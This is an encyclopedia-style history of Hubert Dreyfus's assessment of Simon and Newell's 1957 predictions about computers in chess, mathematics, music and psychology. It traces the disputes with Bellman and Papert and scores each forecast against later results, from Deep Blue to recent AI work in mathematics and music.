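# Hubert Dreyfus's scorecard of Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions for artificial intelligence

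## The four predictions and how Dreyfus came to check them

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), made four forecasts of what digital computers would achieve in chess, mathematics, music and psychology within ten years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of the field, compared the forecasts with the results in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation and again in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He found that the results fell well short of the forecasts and used this as evidence that AI was taking the wrong approach. Writers on AI still quote the predictions, sometimes in shortened form, although how each should be scored depends on its exact wording.

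### The address in Pittsburgh

Simon delivered the forecasts on 14 November 1957 in Pittsburgh, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's twelfth national meeting. The text appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* in the January–February 1958 issue of *Operations Research*, where Simon and Newell (1958) described it as their joint work, which Simon had presented. Simon worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Newell had posts both there and at RAND.

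Operations research is the use of mathematics to improve practical decisions, such as how a factory should schedule its production. Its practitioners were a more natural audience for a talk on thinking machines then than they would be now. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, quotes Simon recalling that people applied the tools of operations research and artificial intelligence side by side to management problems after 1955, and that the two fields separated after about 1960.

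In the extracts that the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, Simon told his listeners that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, meaning those that a person can state in numbers and solve by a known and feasible computation. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and nobody has a formula for the quality of a school system. Most of the important decisions in an organization are ill-structured in this way, Simon argued, and computers had just begun to solve such problems. On the strength of that progress, and of the speed of research, he declared himself "willing to make the following predictions". Within ten years:

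1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. "Most theories in psychology" would be computer programs, or else "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

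Anyone scoring these predictions has to decide what the qualifying words require. If the rules barred computers from the chess championship, a program would not need the title to fulfill the chess forecast, though presumably it would still need to be strong enough to win it. In the mathematics forecast, "important" and "new" rule out a program that only reproves textbook results, and "discover and prove" requires the program to find a statement worth proving as well as its proof. The music forecast leaves the decision to critics without specifying how many must agree.

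The psychology forecast is the hardest to score. "Most" requires some count of the theories in a large and divided science, and the second half of the forecast also allows theories that are not programs but describe how programs behave. Conversable Economist ends the sentence at "qualitative statements", and almost any psychologist of 1957 had already fulfilled that shorter version. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a post to an internet mailing list, gives the longer wording, which Dreyfus also used.

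Simon made a broader claim in the same address. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, points out that Simon gave no explicit timeline for this. The claim therefore does not belong on a ten-year scorecard, although it is often mentioned alongside the four predictions that do.

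### What lay behind the ten years

Simon's confidence rested on heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten the search for a solution without guaranteeing one. An algorithm, in Simon's sense, guarantees a solution but may take impossibly long, because the possibilities multiply with each step. If every step offers thirty choices, there are 810,000 ways to take the first four, and a machine that tries them all soon has too many to get through. People plainly do not try them all, and Simon and Newell thought they could find out which shortcuts people use and write them into programs.

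Both men had come to the idea before they had a machine to try it on. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992), Newell took every class that the mathematician George Pólya taught while he was a physics freshman. Pólya's subject was the informal reasoning people use to find proofs. Simon had studied how managers reach acceptable decisions with limited knowledge and time. Simon learned to program only in the summer of 1954, three years before the Pittsburgh banquet, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

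By then he and Newell, with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw, had the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary logic. It worked by trial and error, using heuristics to compare the current expression with the one to be proved and to prefer steps that reduced the difference. Simon stressed that the program discovered proofs. A simple algorithm is enough to check a proof that someone else has supplied. The Logic Theorist did well for a first attempt, proving 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Dreyfus (1965) reports this figure without dispute in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Newell and Simon listed the program as co-author of a paper they submitted to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected the paper.

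Dreyfus added that a program by the logician Hao Wang later proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without using heuristics. So although the Logic Theorist showed that a machine could find proofs, its success was poor evidence that imitating human shortcuts was the best way to find them.

The successor program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was meant to extend the method beyond logic to any problem with a clear start and a clear goal. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained it with an everyday example, which Dreyfus (1972) quotes at length in *What Computers Can't Do*. A father wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car will not start without a working battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there do not know he needs one, so he telephones them. GPS did the same with symbols.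 It compared the present state with the goal and looked for an operation known to affect the difference it found. If it could not yet apply that operation, it made applying it the next goal. It worked on the difficult differences first, even if that created easier ones. With this method it solved the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating the missionaries.

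Newell and Simon began work on GPS in 1957, but the *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958, more than a year after the banquet. The finished work Simon could present to his audience there was the Logic Theorist and a handful of programs by other people. Dreyfus's book nevertheless presents the predictions as coming just when GPS seemed to be opening the age of intelligent machines.

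That handful nonetheless explains the choice of subjects. One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", Simon said, and several knew the rudiments of chess. A group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board, and Newell, Shaw and Simon would describe their own chess program in 1958. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, using, Simon believed, the counterpoint of Palestrina, and a judge he considered competent had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. The Logic Theorist was the basis for the mathematics forecast, and also for the psychology forecast, because its makers were using it to predict how people behave when they solve the same problems. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) held in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that a theory of problem solving should predict a person's performance on given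 tasks and explain which processes produce it. A program that takes the same steps as the person would do both, and Simon considered such a program to be the theory, just as a set of differential equations is a theory in physics.

In each of the four areas, something already worked a little. In three years Simon had gone from learning to program to having a machine that proved theorems, so ten years looked long enough if progress continued at the same pace. He did warn his audience that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". The forecasts extrapolated from those few results, which could not show whether a method that handled elementary logic would keep working as the problems grew.

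### Bellman's objection

The first published protest came within months from Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell also worked. Bellman had introduced dynamic programming, a method for solving a problem in stages. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, which reached the journal on 20 March 1958, Bellman (1958) mocked the forecasters by offering would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. He also argued, seriously, that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines.

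Acquisition Talk's blog post *General AI and the principle of optimism* reproduces Bellman's own restatement of the four predictions, in which the wording had already changed. Music that critics judged to have considerable aesthetic value became "worthwhile music". The forecast that psychological theories would take the form of programs became one that most of the field would depend on computers. That is much easier to achieve, because a psychologist who uses a computer to analyze data depends on it without holding any theory in the form of a program.

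Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up the charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. They defended the disputed verbs, writing that they had not explained the terms because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". This answered the charge of vagueness, but after claiming that machines create in the ordinary human sense, Simon and Newell could hardly ask anyone to judge a computer's theorem or music by a gentler standard than a mathematician's or a composer's.

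### How Dreyfus came to RAND

In the early 1960s, Dreyfus was teaching philosophical theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, reports that Dreyfus's students told him the computer had made those theories obsolete, and that Marvin Minsky and his colleagues at MIT were on the way to building a machine that would know and perceive for itself. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND who had written a book on dynamic programming with Bellman. Through Stuart, RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's work.

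Dreyfus spent three months at RAND in the summer of 1964, just after filing his doctoral dissertation at Harvard, according to Martin and Williams (2025) in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*. In August he presented his findings in an informal talk. The title of the written version compared AI to alchemy, and RAND was slow to release it. Paul Armer, who had hired Dreyfus, expected an impartial critic but received an attack on the foundations of the field, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. Armer held the paper back, then concluded that an unwelcome verdict "was no reason not to publish it". Brey adds that RAND published it in December 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections. It appeared in a series whose standard notice attributed all opinions to the author and described publication as a courtesy to staff. In June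 1966 *The New Yorker* made the paper the lead item in its "Talk of the Town" column.

Dreyfus complained that philosophers and theologians were debating whether robots could love or make moral choices while taking for granted that computers had mastered simpler things, such as playing games and reading sentences. He blamed the press and some AI researchers for that impression and wanted to test it first. He therefore put the field's own forecasts at the front of the paper, as a standard its members could not call unfair. Later in the paper, he stressed that he was measuring failure "solely against the expectations of those working in the field".

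Dreyfus quoted all four predictions accurately, with their qualifying words. But he put Simon's remark about the whole range of the human mind, which had no deadline, directly before them. In the address it came after them, and a hurried reader of Dreyfus could easily think the ten years covered both. He also named Simon as the only forecaster. The mistake is understandable, because Simon had read the text aloud and said "I", but the published article carried both Simon's and Newell's names. Dreyfus also quotes a 1958 paper in which Newell, Shaw and Simon write that "we have predicted" the theorem and the music. (The paper omits the word "new" from the theorem prediction and the critics from the music prediction.) Four decades later, Simon still called them "our (four) predictions" in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

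Dreyfus set the deadline at November 1967, the tenth anniversary of the address, and hoped that AI researchers would then meet to "measure their vision against reality". He conceded in 1965 that it was "too early to definitively test" the claims, so his first marks, given nearly two years before the deadline, were interim. He justified them by arguing that eight years of work already allowed a meaningful comparison.

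The anniversary meeting never took place. In the 1972 book Dreyfus wrote that the date had gone "unnoticed", and that researchers at their many conferences had not stopped to compare the predictions with what they had achieved. He made the comparison again himself, with the deadline well past. This time he introduced the forecasts with the words "among other things" and listed only three, leaving out music and moving psychology up to third place.

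## The chess prediction

No computer came near the world chess championship by November 1967, so the forecast failed as stated. The disputes are about how weak the programs were when Dreyfus assessed them, whether Simon and his colleagues were open about it, and whether a computer has met the forecast since.

### The programs up to 1965

Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, estimate that a typical position allows about 30 moves and that a game lasts about 40 moves by each side. That creates too many lines of play for any machine to follow them all to the end. It has to stop at some depth, score the positions it has reached, and work backwards, assuming that each player will choose the move that is best for them. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

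Dreyfus started with the Los Alamos program of 1956, which used simple minimax on a six-by-six board. According to Newell, Shaw and Simon's *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), the program looked two moves ahead for each side and scored positions by adding material (the pieces on the board) and mobility (the available moves). Dreyfus called its play "poor but legal".

In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on the full board, examining only moves that looked promising. The mathematician Claude Shannon had already distinguished this selective search, which he called "Type B", from the exhaustive "Type A" in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Dreyfus credited Bernstein's program with two "passable amateur games", a phrase he took from Newell, Shaw and Simon.

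The same three men presented their own program, usually called NSS after their initials, in 1958. They wanted it to choose moves by reasoning as a person does. Newell and Simon later described the rules that such programs use. One rule might propose moves that defend an attacked piece, and another moves that occupy a weak square in the opponent's position. A program could also settle for the first move that scored above a set level. The search trees were small enough to print on a page, and one that Newell and Simon reproduced from a program of their own begins with only five options for Black.

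In their 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon called their program good in the opening but said that it was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could say little about its behavior. Dreyfus found no later detailed report. He counted five or six recorded games, in all of which the program played poorly. In the last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

In 1965, two years before the predicted championship was due, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". The only improvement he saw in nine years was that machines now played on a full-sized board, though still badly. In support, he cited a verdict of "mediocre" on the Los Alamos, IBM and NSS programs. He attributed this verdict to Newell, Shaw and Simon, but his bibliography lists Newell as the sole author of the report it came from.

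The mark was a little harsh. Dreyfus himself had quoted the phrase about passable amateur games a few pages earlier. He also left out a program by Alan Kotok at MIT, which Newell and Simon thought was probably the best so far. It had sometimes done well against quite good players, but only when they gave it odds such as a queen. An extra queen nearly always decides a game between equal players, so including Kotok's program would have made the survey more complete but would not have brought the forecast any closer to success. Newell and Simon themselves claimed only "chess of modest caliber" for the programs of 1964.

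### Did Simon hide the difficulties?

Dreyfus also questioned the field's honesty. He wrote that the chess story could serve as a model for studying how the field produced "intellectual smog". In his telling, the 1958 claims for an unfinished program grew as others repeated them. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a philosophy conference that chess machines would answer a master's moves with textbook replies "up to some point in the middle game". At the same conference the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". Newell, Shaw and Simon, whose program was losing, "kept silent". Dreyfus added that when Simon wrote about chess again, he described a program for "highly creative" end games in an article that "gives the impression that the chess prediction is almost realized".

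That article was *Trial and error search in solving difficult problems* (1962), which Herbert Simon wrote with his son Peter. It dealt with mating combinations, which are sequences of forcing moves that end in checkmate. Its most important rule was to look first at the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. An opponent with few replies cannot easily escape, and the tree of possibilities stays narrow even when the search goes deep. Newell and Simon later gave an example from a game between Edward Lasker and Thomas, in which the method found a mate eight moves ahead after examining 52 branches.

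In the MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) called the accusation outrageous. His first answer was that the 1962 article reported an experiment in which people followed a set of rules, and did not announce a chess machine. Simon called the rules a "program" only by analogy, Papert argued, so there was no reason to discuss the problems of the NSS program. The abstract supports this reading, since Simon and his son put "program" in quotation marks there.

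However, the line between rules for people and rules for machines was less firm than Papert suggested. Two years later, Newell and Simon cited the same article when they presented what they called "a computer program for discovering mating combinations". George Baylor, a student of Simon's, recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he wrote his master's thesis on a mating program that Simon had already begun with his son. Dreyfus probably misread the article, but the mistake was easy to make.

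Papert's point about dates is stronger. The report that called the programs "mediocre" came out in February 1963, four months after the Simons' article, and Dreyfus quoted it only a few pages after accusing the group of silence. Dreyfus also praised a December 1962 report, in which Newell discussed unsolved problems in the organization of the chess program and others, for "a candor rare in the field". A group that published two such reports within four months was not concealing its difficulties. But about two years passed between the defeat of October 1960 and the first of these reports. The frank assessments also came out as RAND memoranda, while the optimistic article appeared in the journal *Behavioral Science*, where outsiders were presumably more likely to see it.

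Dreyfus was plainly at fault in how he quoted Wiener. Papert pointed out that Wiener admitted, right after the quoted passage, that "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Wiener was contrasting chess programs with checkers programs, which he thought much stronger. He may still have overstated how well chess programs played the openings, but he did not describe a machine that could compete with masters. He also did not belong to Simon's group, so an exaggeration by him could not show that Simon had hidden anything. Dreyfus printed the quotation again in 1972, again without the admission.

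Dreyfus also kept the charge against Simon and defended it in note 42 of the 1972 book. In the main text he had complained that the article mentioned its restriction to continuous checks without emphasizing it. Papert had counted four places where the restriction appears. Dreyfus now objected that the abstract doesn't mention forced mates and that the article ends with a claim about chess experts in general. The Simons concluded that experts find combinations "because their programs incorporate powerful selective heuristics" and not because they think faster or remember better than other people.

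Dreyfus is right about the abstract, which presents the paper as an explanation of successful problem solving and doesn't mention mates or checks. He also had reason to distrust the general conclusion. The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot had tried and failed to distinguish strong players from weaker ones by the number of positions they examined. According to Newell and Simon's own summary, he succeeded when he showed players a position for three to seven seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters did this perfectly and weaker players did worse, so perception and memory seemed to matter more than the Simons had allowed.

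Dreyfus had a fair complaint about overgeneralization, but the texts do not support his original charge of deception. An article can claim too much about how experts think without suggesting that a machine is about to become champion, and the passages in note 42 contain nothing about machines. Dreyfus also kept describing the positions as end games after Papert had explained that they were mating attacks from the middle game.

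### MacHack and the mark of 1972

Chess programs improved while the argument went on. Richard Greenblatt at MIT wrote MacHack, and Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against it while another Dreyfus paper, published in 1967, was in press. Dreyfus lost badly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with a single comment, Dreyfus's own remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

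Dreyfus protested that this misrepresented him, because he had stated a fact about 1965 and made no prediction. He repeated the point in note 45 of the 1972 book, this time against Alvin Toffler. Dreyfus read Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* as turning the remark into a claim that no computer would ever play amateur chess. The original wording supports Dreyfus, since the sentence begins with "Still" and mentions the approaching deadline, so it describes how things stood at the time.

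Papert asked whether Dreyfus's remark about chess programs was a mere statement of fact or one with "an intention and a significance". The question was reasonable because Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs in the 1965 paper to support a forecast that significant progress in activities like chess would have to wait for a different kind of computer. MacHack's win did not strictly refute that forecast, since Dreyfus had never said how well a program must play for the progress to count as significant. As Papert noted, Dreyfus could therefore dismiss any particular program as not good enough.

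The game was weak evidence of the program's playing strength. Dreyfus described himself as "a rank amateur", and a program can beat an amateur while remaining far below master level. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the 1972 book in The New York Review of Books, thought that Dreyfus admitted his defeat "a trifle gracelessly". Williams was even less interested in hearing again about the ten-year-old of 1960.

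Tournaments were a better test of MacHack, which entered several and, by Dreyfus's account, won a few games. Greenblatt kept improving it, but it lost every tournament game it played in the two years before Dreyfus's book. In June 1967, the chess master Eliot Hearst saw nothing in its recent results that would require de Groot to revise the low opinion of chess programs he held in 1964, but Papert called its tournament play "creditably good".

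Other researchers claimed much more than the results supported. In November 1966, a year before the deadline, Papert defended Simon's forecast as a reasonable statement of "a possible goal for the near future". In October 1968 Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, wrote that machines "can play chess at championship level". Nothing in MacHack's record comes close to supporting Michie's claim, and Dreyfus was right to object to claims like it.

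In his final assessment, Dreyfus called the computer "at best a class C amateur". In the American rating system, class C is a band for ordinary club players, below classes B and A, experts and masters. Dreyfus did not give a numerical rating, but his assessment put the program several levels below a master and even further below the champion. It was still an improvement, since in 1965 he had said that no program could play even amateur chess, and by 1972 he was placing one in a recognized amateur class. He thought MacHack had now "reached a point of saturation". He may have been right about that program, but chess programs in general continued to improve.

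### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. This was thirty-nine and a half years after the Pittsburgh address, about four times the ten years Simon and Newell had allowed.

Even then, Deep Blue did not become "the world's chess champion". The match was not for the title, which Kasparov kept. He had also beaten an earlier version of the machine in 1996, and a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that the machine was the stronger player. Chess also had two rival champions at the time. Kasparov had broken with the international federation in 1993, and the federation recognized Anatoly Karpov, although most observers considered Kasparov stronger.

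The forecast made an exception for a computer barred by the rules. Computers do not compete for the human title, and they have had their own World Computer Chess Championship since 1974, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. If that counts as being barred, a computer only had to be strong enough to win, and the 1997 match is the earliest good evidence that one was. Anyone who thinks six games are too few can choose a later date, but not a much later one, because programs that run on a phone now outplay every human. The chess forecast is most fairly scored as true in substance, but about thirty years late.

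Deep Blue won by examining more than a hundred million positions a second. Newell and Simon had found no evidence that a person considers more than a hundred positions in an analysis lasting up to fifteen minutes, and they thought that even a generous correction could not double that figure. They wrote in 1964 that programs that search thousands of positions were almost certainly "proceeding quite differently from humans". By this test, Deep Blue's play had very little in common with human thinking. Its method was much closer to Shannon's exhaustive search, although it followed some forcing lines more deeply than others.

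Deep Blue did use rules of thumb, such as scoring an unfinished position, since a player with extra material usually wins but not always. It also used alpha-beta search, a method for skipping lines of play that cannot affect the final choice. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Newell and Simon among the method's several independent inventors. But alpha-beta always finds a move as good as a full search to the same depth would, so it is not a heuristic in Simon's sense of a shortcut without a guarantee. Deep Blue had no equivalent of the shortcuts on which Simon had based his hopes, which let a person ignore nearly everything on the board.

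Hans Berliner, a strong chess player, spent years trying to build a program that played in the human style. He said he had laughed at the 1957 forecast because he saw nothing in the NSS program that resembled even master play. He later entered Carnegie Mellon as a graduate student and worked mainly under Newell. His program CAPS-II reasoned about cause and effect to narrow its search. In the abstract of his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving*, he reported that it could do certain things that other programs could never be extended to do, but also that it "does not play well". After Deep Blue, he doubted that anyone would try the human style again. Berliner recalled that Simon supported the computers regardless, and defended the forecast by saying that such predictions galvanize a field toward important goals.

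Deep Blue's method counts against the reasoning behind the forecast, but not against the forecast itself, which specified only "a digital computer". In a footnote to the 1965 paper, Dreyfus had already observed that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in chess as in logic and checkers, those without had done as well or better. But he did not expect such programs to master chess. He argued that a good player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board and only then starts "counting out" the possible moves. He believed that without the first step the possibilities would overwhelm any machine, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov mainly by counting out.

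## The predictions about mathematics, music and psychology

Chess has tournaments and ratings, so anyone could see how far the programs were from the world championship. Dreyfus had no measure as definite for the other three forecasts. He rejected the mathematics forecast mainly because of a story about a geometry proof, did not score the music forecast, and conceded part of the psychology forecast in an endnote to his 1972 book.

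### The bridge of asses

The *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses, is the traditional name for the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle, which are the angles opposite its two equal sides, are equal. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, wrote in a book review that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had discovered a new proof of the theorem, one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years.

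Suppose the equal sides are AB and AC. A common school proof adds a line from A to the base and compares the two halves. The proof that Ashby admired adds no line and treats the triangle as two, ABC and ACB. Side AB of the first matches side AC of the second, and side AC of the first matches side AB of the second. The angle between these sides is the angle at A in both triangles. Because two sides and the angle between them match, the triangles are congruent, meaning identical in shape and size. The angle at B in the first triangle therefore equals the angle in the same position in the second, which is the angle at C.

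Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around AD 300. He mocked the gap between Ashby's excitement and the "antiquity and triviality" of the result, and concluded that computers were "still a long way" from the important theorem due by 1967.

Papert replied that no computer had found the proof. At a summer meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, Marvin Minsky proposed some rules for a geometry program and tried them by hand before anyone had written the program. To everyone's surprise, they led to the short proof. As people retold the story, "Minsky's rules suggested" became "a computer invented". Gelernter used Minsky's rules in a program that was proving theorems by 1958. According to Papert, Gelernter's papers never mention the *pons asinorum*. Dreyfus had cited those papers without noticing the omission.

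Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus had left out part of a quotation from Ashby. Between the two passages that Dreyfus quoted, Ashby had called the proof "so simple that it can be written in about three lines". Ashby admired the proof because it was short, so he had not misled anyone into thinking that the program had done something difficult.

Papert was right about the cut, but his history makes Ashby's claim look worse. Ashby had gone on to say that the proof settled "forever the question whether a machine can really produce something new", but the proof was not new and a machine had not produced it. Dreyfus recognized that the proof was old, but he too credited it to a machine.

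The forecast still failed. Papert's example of what Gelernter's program could really do was the theorem that a line through the midpoints of a trapezoid's diagonals, if extended, bisects one of the sides. He thought some high school students might envy the program's skill. That was impressive for 1958, but it was still schoolwork. Dreyfus scored the forecast correctly, although his main example was wrong.

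Dreyfus told the story again in 1972. He thanked Papert in the acknowledgments for his help, but he still left out Ashby's remark about simplicity and still credited the proof to Gelernter's machine. He did change one phrase to "antiquity and simplicity", after Papert had accused him of mistaking simplicity for triviality.

### When a computer proved something new

Near the end of the same book, Dreyfus describes a much better test of the forecast, although he did not use it as one. A program called SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics) had solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra that studies certain kinds of ordered sets. Its developers published their account in 1969. SAM derived formulas from a starting set that a mathematician chose. If it began producing trivial results, the mathematician could stop it, add axioms or delete formulas that were leading to them.

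Dreyfus praised SAM as the first successful use of a computer to augment human intelligence instead of replacing it. A person had steered SAM's search, so this praise was consistent with his statement in an earlier chapter that there had been no further progress in "purely mechanical mathematics". SAM's result was new, but few mathematicians outside the specialty would have called it important.

Later candidates fit different parts of the prediction's wording. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. The question dated from 1852, so the theorem was certainly important. But Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves, so a computer did not discover the proof, although they needed one to work through well over a thousand cases.

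In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, which people had tried and failed to prove. The search took about eight days. Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", and EQP showed that they are. If "discover" means finding the proof, as Simon used the word when he talked about the Logic Theorist, 1996 is the earliest good date for the forecast coming true. The remaining doubt is whether the result was important enough, since the conjecture was well known to specialists but not central to mathematics.

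The results of 2026 remove that doubt. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

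People had posed both problems long before, so a very strict reader could still object that the computers did not choose what to prove. The objection is weaker for Navier–Stokes, because nobody knew the answer and the agents had to find it as well as prove it. Credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even so, the mathematics forecast has come true on any ordinary reading. It took 39 years from the Pittsburgh address if the Robbins conjecture was important enough to count, and almost 69 years if it was not.

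### Music

Dreyfus never said whether the music forecast had failed. In the 1965 paper, the word "music" appears only twice, both times in quotations from the forecasters. Dreyfus gave the second quotation in full, including the claim that a computer would "compose music that is regarded as aesthetically significant". When he quoted the passage again in his 1972 book, he ended the sentence after the prediction about a theorem, with a period and no ellipsis. The book's list of forecasts also omits music, and its index has no entry for it.

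Dreyfus gave no reason for leaving out the prediction about music. Perhaps it did not fit his survey, which divided AI into game playing, language translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. He hardly left it out to help his own case, because it would probably have given him another failure to report.

The ILLIAC music that Simon had mentioned in his address was the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson. For much of it, the computer generated notes at random and threw away those that broke the rules of composition it had been given. Hiller and Isaacson called the four movements "experiments". Simon had cited one favorable judge, which was not enough to fulfill a forecast about critics, and no computer piece had a wide reputation among them by 1967.

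David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, came much closer. In the 1980s he began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, a program that takes a composer's scores apart, looks for characteristic patterns and recombines the fragments into new works in the same style. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach, one in Bach's style by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by Cope's program. The audience took the program's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's.

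The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had doubted that a program could write moving music without living something like a human life. He admired some of the program's pieces and found the experience troubling, but he also pointed out that much of their expressiveness was borrowed from the composers it imitated. The forecast did not require originality, so such music could still satisfy it. But Hofstadter is not a music critic. An audience that mistakes a piece for Bach shows that the imitation is convincing, which is not quite the same as judging the music valuable.

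By 2025 anyone could generate a finished song from a short written description. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose music was made with AI, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify that summer, and other AI-made songs reached Billboard charts. Press coverage of the band focused more on whether it existed than on whether its songs were good. Streams and sales measure popularity, but Simon and Newell had chosen critics as the judges. A lenient scorer could count the music prediction as fulfilled based on the reception of Cope's program in the 1990s, while a strict one would want a body of favorable reviews by critics who knew a computer had written the music.

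### Psychology and note 49

The psychology forecast was the only one Dreyfus judged favorably. He gave no explicit verdict on it in his 1965 paper, but in note 49 of his 1972 book he wrote that it had "indeed been partially fulfilled, although there are still plenty of behaviorists". Behaviorists explained what people do through stimulus and response, without describing mental steps in between. The concession is easy to miss because Dreyfus says in the main text that he has covered only two of the predictions.

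Dreyfus then took back most of the credit. He said that replacing behaviorist models with computer models was "by no means obviously a step forward". A computer that played master-level chess would be an achievement, but a psychology full of computer programs would be one only if the programs described how people think.

Dreyfus's evidence came from Newell and Simon's own test of the General Problem Solver. They gave people logic problems and a list of rules for changing one expression into another, and asked them to talk aloud as they worked. They then compared the record of what each person said, called a protocol, with the program's trace, a printed list of its steps on the same problem.

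In the trace that Dreyfus reprints, GPS begins with an expression meaning "if R then not P, and if not R then Q" and has to turn it into one meaning "not both P and not Q". It first tried a rule that allows either half of an "and" statement to stand alone, but gave up on both halves because one lacked Q and the other lacked P. In the protocol that Dreyfus quotes, the human subject considered the same rule and also dropped it because it would eliminate P or Q. Agreement of this kind made Newell and Simon hopeful.

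They also listed five exceptions "of varying degrees of seriousness", and Dreyfus examined two of them. In one, the subject applied both forms of the splitting rule in a single step, while GPS considered them one after the other. Newell and Simon suggested that the subject might have followed the program's steps silently and reported the results together. They called this an example of parallel processing, meaning several operations at once. Dreyfus thought in 1965 that the subject had "probably" seen that the two halves played the same role and treated them as one case. In 1972 he changed "probably" to "possibly", but added a new reason to doubt the other explanation. He reported that Simon, in a 1968 lecture at MIT, said he did not believe parallel processing played a role in thinking and could not remember ever thinking it did.

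The other exception was more damaging. The subject realized that he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression, and went back to correct the earlier step. GPS applied the rule to the expression it had reached and carried on. Newell and Simon admitted that the subject's behavior implied "a mechanism (maybe a whole set of them) that is not in GPS", and proposed giving the program some hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus compared this to ancient astronomers adding epicycles, or extra circles, to their theory of the planets whenever an observation did not fit. The subject had somehow known which step to revisit, but a program that had to recheck every past step would, Dreyfus argued, soon be overwhelmed.

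Dreyfus also joked that Galileo would not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. The comparison is too harsh, because Newell and Simon could find the five exceptions only because their program made definite predictions about each step, and they published the exceptions themselves. A theory that credited the subject with "insight" would not have predicted the steps at all, so it could not have failed in this way. Dreyfus was more justified in objecting to their conclusion that the "free behavior of a reasonably intelligent human" follows from a finite set of definite laws, since one imperfect match on a logic exercise could not support such a broad claim.

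A later addition to the program gave Dreyfus a stronger argument. To imitate the way people plan, Newell, Shaw and Simon divided the twelve logic rules into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program ignored the small differences, solved the simplified problem and used that solution as an outline for the full one. Dreyfus held that recognizing what matters in a problem is the most important part of solving it, and that the programmers had done this themselves when they sorted the rules before the program started. The program could therefore describe how someone uses such a distinction without explaining how people arrive at it.

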